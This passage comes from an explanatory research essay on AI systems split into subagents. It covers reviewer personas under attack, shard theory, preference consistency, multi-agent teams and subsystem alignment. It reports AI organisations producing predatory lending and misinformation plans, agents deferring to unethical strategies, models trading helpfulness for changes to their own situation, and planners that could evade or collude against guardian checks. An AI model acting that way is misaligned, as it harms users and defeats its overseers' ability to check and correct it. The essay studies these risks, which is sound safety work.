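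The second persona's reviews are most accurate when the program reruns the whole conversation with the adapter on, which slightly changes the internal states (second-to-last row of the table). They are less accurate when it reads the states from which the main persona produced the answer (last row). This slightly weakens the claim that the second persona reads the first one's thoughts, because it may be reconstructing why it would have written such an answer. That would still require knowledge of the invented preferences, but not a record of the original computation.

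In a separate experiment, Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much the reviewer relies on such a record. They trained Google's model Gemma to review its own answers, then swapped the system prompts, the standing instructions that had led to good or bad answers. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. When they trained Gemma on answers from a different model, Qwen, it could not use any memory of its own reasoning, and the same swap lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. They attribute the remaining 4.7 points to real self-knowledge, though they call the estimate approximate. By that estimate, about half of the effect comes from surface clues.

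The second persona couldn't report invented statistics without specific training, the only kind of fault for which this was true. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the model may make up a number without representing it as false. If so, neither persona has the information needed to report the fault, and changing the persona can't help.

The researchers described the two personas as having separate goals and tried to test this by having an AI system trick the personas. In 30 attempts aimed only at making the main persona produce harmful answers, the second persona never approved one. Attacks that targeted the second persona's review succeeded after about four attempts on average. One model withstood 50 attempts when a sentence about noticing the attack was added to the start of the review, but no added wording helped another model. The tests show that an attack can mislead the main persona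 without misleading the second, but this would also be true if the second were only a classifier that sorts answers into good and bad.

So the personas share knowledge and differ in what they will say. Of the four cases, they are closest to two drives with the same senses, if the second persona has a drive at all. They never compete, because the program decides which one writes. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) has since used the method as a baseline for other ways of getting a model to report on itself.

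### Cheese in the corner

An older source for the idea that one trained network might have several goals is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. They argued that training by reward builds up many "shards" in a learner, rather than the goal of getting reward. Each shard influences decisions in situations similar to those where it led to reward before. For example, a person may have one shard that responds to seeing sweets and another that responds to thinking about a doctor's appointment.

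The best-known test of the theory used a small network trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When researchers later put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by Turner and others, reports eleven channels inside the network that track where the cheese is. By changing the activity in these channels, the researchers could often steer the network towards a square they chose. When they subtracted the difference that the cheese made to the network's internal state, the network behaved much as if the cheese weren't there.

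This evidence goes further than the language-model cases. The experimenters found an internal signal for a target and moved it, and the network's behaviour followed across many mazes. The results show that one network can learn two targets from training that never distinguished them, and that the targets' influence varies with the maze's layout. But the experiments changed the network's representation of where the cheese was, not of what its moves would lead to. A learned rule such as "move towards whatever these channels mark" would respond the same way. The pulls towards the two targets are context-dependent goals in the paper's sense, but the results don't show that either pull had its own planning. The network was also far smaller and simpler than a language model and learned by reward alone.

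### How consistent are a model's choices?

If separate subagents competed to control a model's choices, we might expect its preferences to be inconsistent, with cycles like the one that majority voting produced over three pizzas. Choosing between each pair of three options has eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked many language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The larger models were more consistent, and the largest produced cycles less than 1% of the time. A single utility scale also fitted the larger models' choices better than the smaller models' choices.

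Anthropic tested a case in which two sets of values might compete. Its models express preferences that it didn't directly train about their own situation, such as having a say in their training. The researchers asked the models to choose between getting such a change and either helping a user or preventing a harm. Mythos Preview chose the change in 83% of cases when the alternative was saving a user several hours, but in only 12% when the alternative was sparing someone a minor harm, such as an insult. A single scale that ranked preventing harm first, the change second and a little help third would produce the same pattern.

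The answers were fairly stable too. Each question appeared 30 times with different wordings and orders, and Mythos Preview gave an answer other than its usual one 8% of the time. With two options, this rate can't exceed 50%, and it was below 24% for every model tested.

The framing of the question mattered much more. Opus 4.6 chose the change over minor help 47% of the time when the question was neutral, 80% when it began by saying that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and 90% with a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. A model can therefore be consistent within each framing and still have no fixed trade-off between the two values. This is context dependence again, though mild, since the order of the models stayed the same under every framing.

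When Opus 5 chose a change to its own situation, 68% of its responses argued that the change would benefit users. Excluding those responses lowered the rate at which it chose such changes over being helpful from 41% to 26%, according to Anthropic. In many cases, then, what looks like a conflict between self-interest and helpfulness is a factual judgement about what helps users, though the model's stated reason may not be the real one.

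Consistent choices don't rule out subagents, since a system that adds up its parts' scores never produces a cycle. Forced choices also hide incomplete preferences, because a model that can't compare two options still has to pick one. The low rate of cycles does count against subagents that settle everything by majority vote.

### Failure without a direction

A model with a fixed wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, measures whether models do this by running the same task repeatedly and splitting the error into two parts:

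$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter. Incoherence is the variance's share of the total error. If the right answer is 10 and a model always outputs 14, its squared error is 16 and its incoherence is 0. If it outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half, its squared error is still 16, but its average answer is 10, so its incoherence is 1.

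Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. This can be true even though larger models have been found to have more consistent preferences, because a model can rank outcomes consistently in one-line questions and still act inconsistently in a task with a hundred steps.

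The measure needs care with rare failures. Count a misaligned answer as 1 and a good one as 0, with 0 as the target. If the model fails with probability $p$, the squared error is $p$, the squared bias is $p^2$, and the incoherence is

$$\frac{p-p^2}{p}=1-p$$

For the question about the fishing trip, $p$ was 0.087, so the incoherence is 0.91. For the models that gave their name as Hitler nearly every time, the incoherence is close to 0. Any occasional failure will look incoherent by this calculation, whatever its cause.

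High incoherence is evidence against a single fixed wrong goal that controls every run. It is weaker evidence against several goals, because two subagents that took control at random would also make the results vary between runs. Subagents and competing response tendencies should look different within a run. A subagent in control would work towards its goal for many steps and adjust to obstacles, whereas a model with two nearly equal response tendencies could change direction at the next word, as Opus 4.6 did when it switched between 24 and 48.

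## What happens when separate models work as one system?

When a system consists of several running models, each has its own context window, so the boundaries between the parts are clear and it is easy to show that they hold separate information. Showing that they have separate goals is harder, because the parts are often copies of one model that a developer has told to work together.

### One task, several context windows

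In a common design, a lead agent divides a task among workers. If the household assistant worked this way and the family asked for a week away in March, it would go through these steps:

1. The lead agent reads the request and splits it into jobs, such as finding free dates and checking which trips would suit the grandfather.
2. The program starts a worker for each job. A worker is a new run of a language model, with its own context window, a role, a written assignment and some tools. One worker can open the calendar and another the medical file.
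3. Each worker calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it has finished its job.
4. The workers send short reports to the lead agent.
5. The lead agent merges the reports into an answer or hands out more work.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a centralised system. In a decentralised system, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid system has a lead agent but also lets workers message each other. In an independent system, the workers never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs.

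Copies of one model share their weights and differ only in their instructions and context. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, write agent $i$'s context after $t$ steps as

$$c_i^{t}=\bigcup_{s=1}^{t}\{(o_i^{s},n_i^{s})\}$$

where $o_i^s$ is the agent's own output at step $s$ and $n_i^s$ is the set of messages it received. An agent's knowledge therefore has a shared part and a private part. Both of the assistant's workers know that high altitude can strain a weak heart, because they learned it in training. Only the worker with the medical file knows about the operation in February, unless it mentions the operation in a message.

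Messages also lose information. If a worker reads forty pages and reports in a hundred words, most of what it read never reaches the lead agent. Kim and colleagues count this compression as part of a "coordination tax" that a single agent avoids by keeping everything in one history.

Separate context windows don't guarantee that information stays separate. In a 2026 incident that the evaluation organisation METR investigated, agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged messages. A developer who relies on the separation has to check it, or enforce it with conventional software, as designs with fixed read permissions do.

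### Do agents pool their private facts?

Social psychologists have studied a similar problem in human groups since Stasser and Titus introduced hidden-profile tasks in 1985. In these tasks, the facts that all members share point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by also combining the private facts that each member has. According to *Consilience* (2026), a meta-analysis found that groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

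Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks of this kind for language models. In one, four agents choose between three places to go in a disaster. They all read that West City lies across a bridge and has well-stocked hotels, that East Town lies through a tunnel and offers shelter, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

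- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, so only the driveway to North Hill remains. Nobody tells the agents that their facts differ.

Across 15 models, agents in groups chose correctly after discussion 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best groups, at 67.1%, but that was 31 percentage points below a single copy of the model with all the facts.

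These figures don't show how often an ordinary team fails, because Li and colleagues generated most of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and kept only those that agents with partial information got right at most 20% of the time before any discussion. People also struggle with such problems. On three of the tasks, human accuracy was 38.5% after a group discussion and 60.4% when individuals had every fact.

Agents could fail because they don't share their facts or because they can't reason with those facts. To find out which, the researchers changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

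| How the agents communicate | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and a doubt about the favourite, then all decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| The program puts all of each agent's facts in its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that when the agents share all their information, they nearly always reach the right answer. They can therefore reason with the facts once they have them. The row also tests whether the agents had separate goals as well as separate information, and nothing suggests that their goals differed.

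The gain in the third row may be smaller on other tasks. With ordinary discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an unusually low 17.3% on these 18 tasks, compared with 55% on the full set of 65.

Instructing the agents helped less than changing the procedure. GPT-4.1 groups scored about 23% on three tasks. Telling the agents that their information might differ raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. A single agent with all the facts scored 73.3%. Telling one agent in four to disagree raised GPT-4.1's score to 49.2%, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6% because it disrupted agents that had already been pooling their facts well.

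Li and colleagues also report that larger groups do worse. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. But the evidence that size itself was the cause is weak, because each group size had its own tasks, each size above four had only five tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

The result also depends on what the agents exchange. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) compares sending probabilities, sending facts, and asking questions first. Probabilities are enough only if each agent reports exactly the probability that its evidence implies. In Mongin's urn example, averaging their estimates left both parties wrong, but telling each other "I drew white" would have corrected them.

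### When do several agents beat one?

In a hidden-profile task, the experimenter gives the agents different information, but in most real systems the developer can choose between one agent that reads everything and several that divide the reading. Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these choices so far. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with agents working alone or in one of four kinds of team. They ran 260 combinations of model, design and task set, and gave teams and single agents the same limit on total reasoning steps.

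The table shows a single agent's average success rate and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst kinds of team. For example, +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Using a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
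| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

Financial analysis divides naturally because one worker can read news and regulations while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the lead agent then combines their findings. Crafting in Minecraft doesn't divide this way. A single agent can make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although the lookup takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents had almost no private information to contribute, so the team used its budget on unnecessary messages.

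Kim and colleagues' statistical model puts the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%, above which adding agents tends to make results worse. The table has exceptions in both directions: one kind of team did slightly better on office work, and another did much worse on the command line. The model explains only about 37% of the variation in results that the researchers held back from fitting it, but it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out cases. On average across all the results, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

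The models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier. If the turning point holds, stronger models will pass it on more tasks and have less to gain from teamwork. The turning point may not hold when people are involved. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the agents in all six sets of tasks worked without further human input after receiving their instructions.

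Adding more copies of one model doesn't reliably help either. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that accuracy on reasoning tasks fell sharply once a team grew beyond its best size. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy only got worse as the team grew.

### Twelve tasks for AI organisations

A team can also behave differently from a single agent when success conflicts with ethics. Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, compared single agents with what they call AI organisations, teams of agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1 for every agent.

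In ten of the twelve tasks, the organisation was a consultancy writing a proposal for a client. Each task was based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. The clients wanted help with social media growth, trade under sanctions, hospital costs, election sentiment, painkiller sales, loan profits, layoffs, a company's valuation, a car plant, and interest-free payment plans. In the loan task, for example, the bank explained that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of minorities who kept refinancing their loans and paying late fees.

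The consultancy's manager, specialist and intern agents exchanged emails, and an agent called the communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and simulated a discussion between them before writing its own proposal.

The other two tasks were for a software team. A project manager divided the work into tickets, and coding agents wrote the programs and approved each other's work. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views, from a collection in which false articles tended to attract more. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

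Seven language models graded each proposal on two scales from 1 to 7. The business scale came from consulting competitions, and the ethics scale from Anthropic's constitution. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the programs and measured business success by views or cost, and ethics by the share of false articles or missed sepsis cases. They converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The ethics score therefore measures how well behaviour fits certain standards, mainly the developer's own, not whether it is ethical in every sense.

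The organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics in all three settings.

| Setting | Business: organisation minus single agent | Ethics: organisation minus single agent | Ethics difference with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, ten tasks | +0.550 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

In a summary of the study on Anthropic's research blog, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on the loan task, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed programmes to improve customers' financial health. The organisation proposed finding customers by low-income postcode, giving them loans that led to refinancing after 18 months, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators.

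### How much of the gap comes from the scoring?

On the original seven-point scale, single agents in the consultancy tasks scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the difference was 2.27 points, or 78% of the full gap.

The graders might also have rewarded cautious wording. To check this, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company followed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the models gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The human raters also found a clear gap, though a smaller one. Only one person rated each proposal, so nobody knows how well raters would have agreed.

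The business score is more doubtful. Its rubric grades proposals on whether they address the client's problem rather than switching to a "more generic or ethical problem". A single agent that offered the bank a fairer lending programme therefore lost business points for the same choice that earned it ethics points. Some of the organisations' apparent effectiveness in the consultancy tasks comes from how they were scored. This objection doesn't apply to the software tasks, where the differences were much smaller but still present.

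### Missing information, narrow roles or deference

Shen and colleagues offer two explanations, based on reading transcripts. First, dividing a task gives each agent a narrow problem, and ethical constraints tend to be lost unless someone writes them into its assignment. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those responsible for web searches or financial projections mostly didn't. Second, objections didn't spread. Agents focused on their own jobs ignored emails about ethics and left the objectors out of later ones.

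One run of the news task shows how a constraint can get lost. The brief asked for at least five million views and less than 5% misinformation. The single agent ranked each article by

$$\text{engagement}\times(1-0.7\times\text{misinformation risk})$$

With engagement at 0.8, an article with a risk of 0.9 scores 0.30 and one with a risk of 0.1 scores 0.74. One agent in the software team wrote documentation that also promised to minimise misinformation, although it gave the limit as 20%. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which used

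$$0.7\times\text{misinformation score}+0.3\times\text{confidence}$$

At a confidence of 0.9, the riskier article now scores 0.90 and the safer one 0.34. Neither the team's program nor the single agent's met the brief. Misinformation made up 88% of what the team's program recommended and 20% of what the single agent's did, while the programs got 4.1 million and 2.7 million views respectively.

The team's formula doesn't include predicted views, so it may be a mistake rather than an attempt to win traffic. The formula would make sense for deciding which articles a moderator should check first. Shen and colleagues say that neither agent could see the other's work, but the coding agents shared a codebase, so they could probably have read each other's files.

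This makes it unclear whether the agents lacked information or just kept to their roles. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a blog post about an informal experiment, favours the second explanation. In the experiment, a team of agents gradually formed a false picture of its situation, while a single agent in the same scenario did not. The post speculates that the models avoid going beyond their job descriptions.

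Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving every agent in the consultancy the full request and all the emails while keeping the roles the same. Missing information would be the likely cause if the ethics gap disappeared, and the roles would be if it remained. Shen and colleagues varied who could email whom in a sample of 90 organisations, which made little difference. This is only weak evidence against the missing-information explanation, because an agent that can email an objector may not do so.

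Excluding objectors could also produce a gap without any difference in knowledge or goals, as an invented example shows. Suppose every copy of a model objects to a request 60% of the time, at random. A single agent then goes ahead in 40% of cases. An organisation of five copies that goes ahead whenever at least two are willing does so in

$$1-0.6^5-5\times0.4\times0.6^4\approx 66\%$$

of cases. The copies' values are identical, and the increase comes entirely from the arbitration rule.

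Some agents gave way even though they had the relevant information. In another run of the news task, the agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction between models can magnify individual biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, depending in unexpected ways on the size of the group. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) attributes collective misalignment to conformity.

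The results varied widely by model. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed little or no gap in most scenarios, because single copies already gave unethical advice. Organisations of GPT-5-mini did worse at business than single agents, partly because they often failed to send emails in the right format. Separate context windows therefore don't produce the gap by themselves. Shen and colleagues say in their introduction that simple reviews by other agents didn't close the gap, but they give no results for such a test.

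### Where conflicting goals come from

Multi-agent systems already have parts with separate information. When those parts have conflicting goals, it is usually because a developer or experimenter gave them conflicting instructions. The agents in an AI organisation work towards a common goal by definition, and the agents in the hidden-profile tasks were all looking for the right answer. The agent that disagreed with its group was following an instruction in its prompt.

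Shen and colleagues created a conflict in the same way when they told some agents in an organisation to ignore ethics. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, provide a measure for such a group, the probability that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals. If seven agents in a group of ten care about ethics and three have instructions to ignore it, and the two goals exclude each other, the probability is

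$$\frac{2\times7\times3}{10\times9}\approx0.47$$

If all ten agents have the same instructions, the measure is zero. It can describe a conflict but can't detect one, because calculating it requires already knowing each agent's goal.

In Shen and colleagues' sample, for every organisation whose agents had mixed instructions, some organisation with uniform instructions did at least as well on both business and ethics, and better on one of the two. Adding a few agents told to ignore ethics lowered the ethics score without a proportionate gain in business.

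Goals assigned this way last only as long as the instructions do. Conflict could last longer if the parts were different models. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.1 responded differently to the same requests when working alone, so they could disagree within one organisation without being told to. To find out whether they had conflicting goals or only different habits, a developer could give both models the same role and emails, then change which loans would harm the borrowers.

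## What would partition change for alignment?

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people responsible for it intend. To align a partitioned system, a developer has to give each part the right goal, ensure that the part answering a question can access the relevant information, and choose an arbitration rule that turns acceptable proposals into acceptable actions. That access and the arbitration rule also have to keep working when one part becomes more capable than the others.

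### Parts with aims of their own

In *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant warn that a capable system may have adversaries inside it as well as outside. They give three reasons why a part might pursue a goal other than the whole system's.

Splitting up a task may be the only efficient way to do it. In an example published by MIRI, a research institute, an agent that builds houses needs a part that works on stairs. That part should treat stairs as part of a house, because if its only goal were to build stairs, it would have no reason to leave room for a kitchen.

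Giving the part that goal is difficult because the part has to refer to the larger goal without containing a second complete house-builder. If it has only a rough stand-in for the larger goal, it might learn to convince the rest of the system that the stairs are good instead of making good stairs.

The remaining reason is search, in which a program tries many solutions and keeps what works, as in training a neural network. Designers use it when they can't divide a problem any further. The search may find a mesa-optimiser, a solution that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. That goal only has to be useful in the cases the search tried. For example, a search for a system that makes pizza might produce a part whose goal is to knead dough, which is useful only until there is enough dough.

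Demski and Garrabrant think the problem may be manageable when people design the parts or the system creates them explicitly. Parts found by search are harder to manage because nobody wrote down their goals, and testing may not reveal them. For example, a program that should print only 1s might do so for a very long time and then print a 0. The longest possible wait among programs of a given length grows faster with that length than any computable function, so no practical number of correct outputs can prove that an arbitrary program is safe. This limit applies only to testing by outputs, and someone who could understand the code might settle the matter quickly.

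### Can a subgoal have limits?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that it seems to assume every subagent has a long-term goal. When he writes a post, he tries to write a good one without thinking about his wider goals, but he doesn't recheck every word. A subagent could likewise have limited time, have a limited set of actions, or use only normal strategies. A developer could impose some of these limits on the household assistant's planner more effectively than others.

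A time limit is easy to enforce by shutting the planner down after ten minutes. But if the planner can leave notes for its next run, fifty runs could amount to one long project.

Ordinary software can also restrict the planner's actions, for example by accepting only the name of a trip from a list. Another commenter, who builds machine-learning models, argued that this is often enough. One of his models only selects which items to show a user, and he thought little could go wrong even if a superhuman AI replaced it. The risk depends on the worst output the software permits. If the mountain week is on the list, a planner that can only name trips can still send the grandfather there a month after his heart operation.

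"Only normal strategies" is harder to enforce because it concerns how the planner searches. Jessica Taylor proposed a formal version in 2015, called quantilisation. The planner starts from a trusted source of ordinary plans, such as those human travel agents make, ranks them, and picks at random from the best fraction $f$. If one ordinary plan in a thousand is dangerous, then

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le\frac{0.001}{f}$$

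because at worst all the dangerous plans are among the best-ranked ones. Picking from the top tenth gives a risk of at most 1%, and picking from the top hundredth gives at most 10%. With the top thousandth, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. The developer can therefore choose how much quality to give up for safety, but needs a trusted source of plans first. A planner of this kind also has no particular reason to build the same limit into any helper it creates.

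Garrabrant's answer to another commenter shows why limits are less reliable when a search finds the part. His example was a part meant to keep the system's picture of the world accurate. Its designers would give it a modest goal, such as being more accurate than any slightly altered picture. A part that pursues accuracy above all else behaves the same way on a small scale, so the search could find that part instead. At the extreme, it might distort its picture to gain control and then make the world more predictable by destroying whatever is surprising. Garrabrant called this pretty unrealistic and thought a failure in some random direction was much more likely.

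Shah is right that a subagent needn't have an unlimited goal, and a developer can limit its time and actions from outside. But his objection doesn't show that training will produce limited goals. A planner whose goal is to find one good trip and a planner whose goal is to control every future holiday could make the same proposal in a ten-minute test.

### Three ways the household assistant could fail

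Suppose the planner also answers the family's questions, and it knows that one family in twenty includes someone who shouldn't sleep at high altitude. The daughter asks whether the mountain hotel is safe for everyone. The planner can't read the medical file, so it honestly replies that it is 95% sure. Over a thousand families, it would be right about 950 times, and an auditor would find its answers truthful and well calibrated. But the guardian knows which fifty families are at risk, and all fifty get the same reassuring answer. Training the planner to be more honest won't help, so the developer has to send such questions to the guardian or have the planner tell the family which files it can't read.

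The assistant can also fail when both parts are acceptable but the arbitration rule isn't. The assistant originally chose the lake by adding the parts' scores. Suppose an update then makes the planner score trips on a scale ten times as large.

| Option | Planner, new scale | Guardian | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week in the mountains | 60 | −8 | 52 |
| Two days at a nearby lake | 40 | −1 | 39 |
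| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant now chooses the mountains, although each part ranks the trips as before. Anyone who audits the parts separately will find nothing wrong. A similar problem may have affected the teams of AI agents that gave less ethical advice than single agents, because some members objected and the procedure let the others carry on.

In the last case, one part has a bad goal, but other parts outweigh it until conditions change. Suppose training has given the planner the goal of filling rooms at one mountain hotel. The guardian rejects nearly all the dangerous plans, so the assistant seems safe. Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* (2018) warns about designs like this, which work only while their parts are about equally capable. If the planner becomes much more capable than the guardian, it may find plans that exploit the guardian's weaknesses.

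Even a crude search could do this. If the guardian wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ dangerous plans gets through is

$$1-0.999^n$$

With ten attempts, the chance is 1%. If the developer installs a faster planner that can make 5,000 attempts, the chance rises to 99.3%, even though the guardian is no worse. A planner that learned which dangers the guardian overlooks would need far fewer attempts. A similar change could happen without an upgrade if the arbitration rule gives more control to whichever part better predicts incoming messages.

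A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* was ambivalent about this worry because developers can often get strong empirical evidence about it. Developers could, for example, test the guardian against each new planner before installing it. Another commenter saw no general reason to expect parts trained in the same way to differ much in power. Both points are reassuring when developers upgrade and test the parts together, but less so if the planner can recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

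### Separating planning from wanting

Partition could also make a system safer if it keeps the ingredients of agency apart. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas list four: goals, awareness of the situation, the capacity to plan, and the capacity to act. A person making tea has all four, since they want tea, know where the kettle is, can work out that they should go downstairs, and can use their hands to make it.

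People already divide goals, knowledge, planning and action among themselves. A client has a goal and hires a consultant to plan. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies the knowledge, planning and action, and tries to follow the patient's wishes. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas argue that AI could make such divisions more complete. In the household assistant, the family could write down its goal, the guardian could report the medical facts, and a simple booking program could carry out the approved plan. The planner would only work out which trip fits the goal and facts it receives. It could do this without having the trip as a goal of its own, just as a person can work out how to break into a house without wanting to break in.

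A planner with no goal of its own has no reason to deceive the guardian. It should also be easier to inspect, because the developer could ask it for the most restful trip and then the most tiring one, using the same facts. If it recommended the same hotel both times, it might have a motive of its own, or just a habit of naming that hotel. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute likewise argues that building AI as a set of task-focused services can make alignment easier.

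Cotton-Barratt and Douglas are more tentative. They ask whether separate components would be easier to inspect and verify, and they warn that it may be hard to develop strong general planning without accidentally including some goal. A commenter added that the four ingredients are hard to separate, because a capable agent makes plans to learn more about its situation, and what it needs to learn depends on its goal. The commenter also expected parts that developed together to work better than parts combined arbitrarily.

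Even if the planner has no goal, the assembled assistant may still be an agent. Anyone who can edit the written goal can use the same planner for another purpose.

### A refrigerator in the toaster

Internal checks work only while the parts stay independent. Subagents with vetoes may have a reason to sign contracts that make them act like one agent. A guardian that has agreed to let some trips through in exchange for concessions on others no longer checks the trips it lets through. Parts may also work around the boundaries between them. For example, if the guardian can read only trip descriptions, the planner could learn to leave out the altitude.

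The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects more generally to designs that depend on opposition. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an advanced AI should be designed so that its operators never come into conflict with it. If the AI is searching for a way to defeat their safety measures, the design has already failed, even if the search finds nothing. Nor should a design include parts that work against each other, like a toaster with a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast. Barriers are still worthwhile as a fallback, just as engineers build a containment shell for a nuclear power plant even though they don't intend the core to melt.

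The principle concerns operators and their AI, but the same reasoning applies to a system's parts. Demski and Garrabrant also recommend a unified system whose parts don't work against each other, and they warn against relying on outsmarting an intelligent part.

How well the guardian works depends on whether the planner is trying to get past it. Suppose an honest planner makes one proposal per trip, and one proposal in a hundred is dangerous by accident. The guardian misses one dangerous plan in a thousand, so only one trip in 100,000 is dangerous and approved. Against the planner that made 5,000 attempts, the same guardian almost always failed. The objection is therefore to an assistant whose safety depends on the guardian repeatedly stopping a planner that is working against it, not to having a guardian. The low figure for the honest planner also assumes that the two parts make unrelated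 mistakes. If both learned from the same texts that altitude is harmless after surgery, the guardian would approve the dangerous plans that the planner proposed because of that mistake.

Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI reliably welcome such checks. In Arbital's off-switch example, an AI that simply values having the switch will want people not to press it, while one that values the switch being pressed when people want that has a reason to stop them from wanting it. Similarly, a planner trained to value the guardian's approval has a reason to make the guardian less demanding. Until someone solves this, a developer may have to use opposing parts as a fallback, with no guarantee that the fallback won't be needed.

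### Kulveit's theory of agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, whose research group studies systems made up of both humans and AIs, argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when useful ideas were scattered across military strategy, gambling and ethics.

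Kulveit wants the theory to meet three requirements. It should describe the whole and its parts with the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also be able to describe real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a whole that gains agency at its parts' expense. Finally, its objects should represent something like beliefs and goals. A corporation, for example, can believe something its employees don't, and can have the goal of making them more loyal.

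*A Phylogeny of Agents* gives a reason to want a common description. A fully automated firm could be described as a market, a system that makes predictions or a utility maximiser, and it could count as aligned under one description and misaligned under another.

A successful theory might predict how a system's values change. Kulveit imagines an AI that has several drives and prepares data for its own further training. If the part that tracks helpfulness writes most of the data, it may strengthen itself at the expense of the part that tracks harmlessness. The theory should predict when this happens and when the balance between the parts is stable. Kulveit would also like a formal definition of a whole being "kind" to its parts, rather than suppressing them as some people suppress their own desires. A developer could then try to prove that a training process is kind in this sense.

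The logarithmic pools that Lee and colleagues studied meet the first requirement, since combining several probability distributions gives another distribution. A useful definition of a kind pool would have to allow for fair losses. If a pool were kind only when every member was better off in it, any compromise between the planner and the guardian over going or staying at home would be unkind, because two agents that disagree about two outcomes can't both gain.

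One commenter asked Kulveit if the key question was still whether the top-level agent is aligned. He replied that the top level needn't be the most powerful one. If the parts are more powerful than the whole, aligning the whole may do little to control them.

### Would a divided AI be too disorganised to take over?

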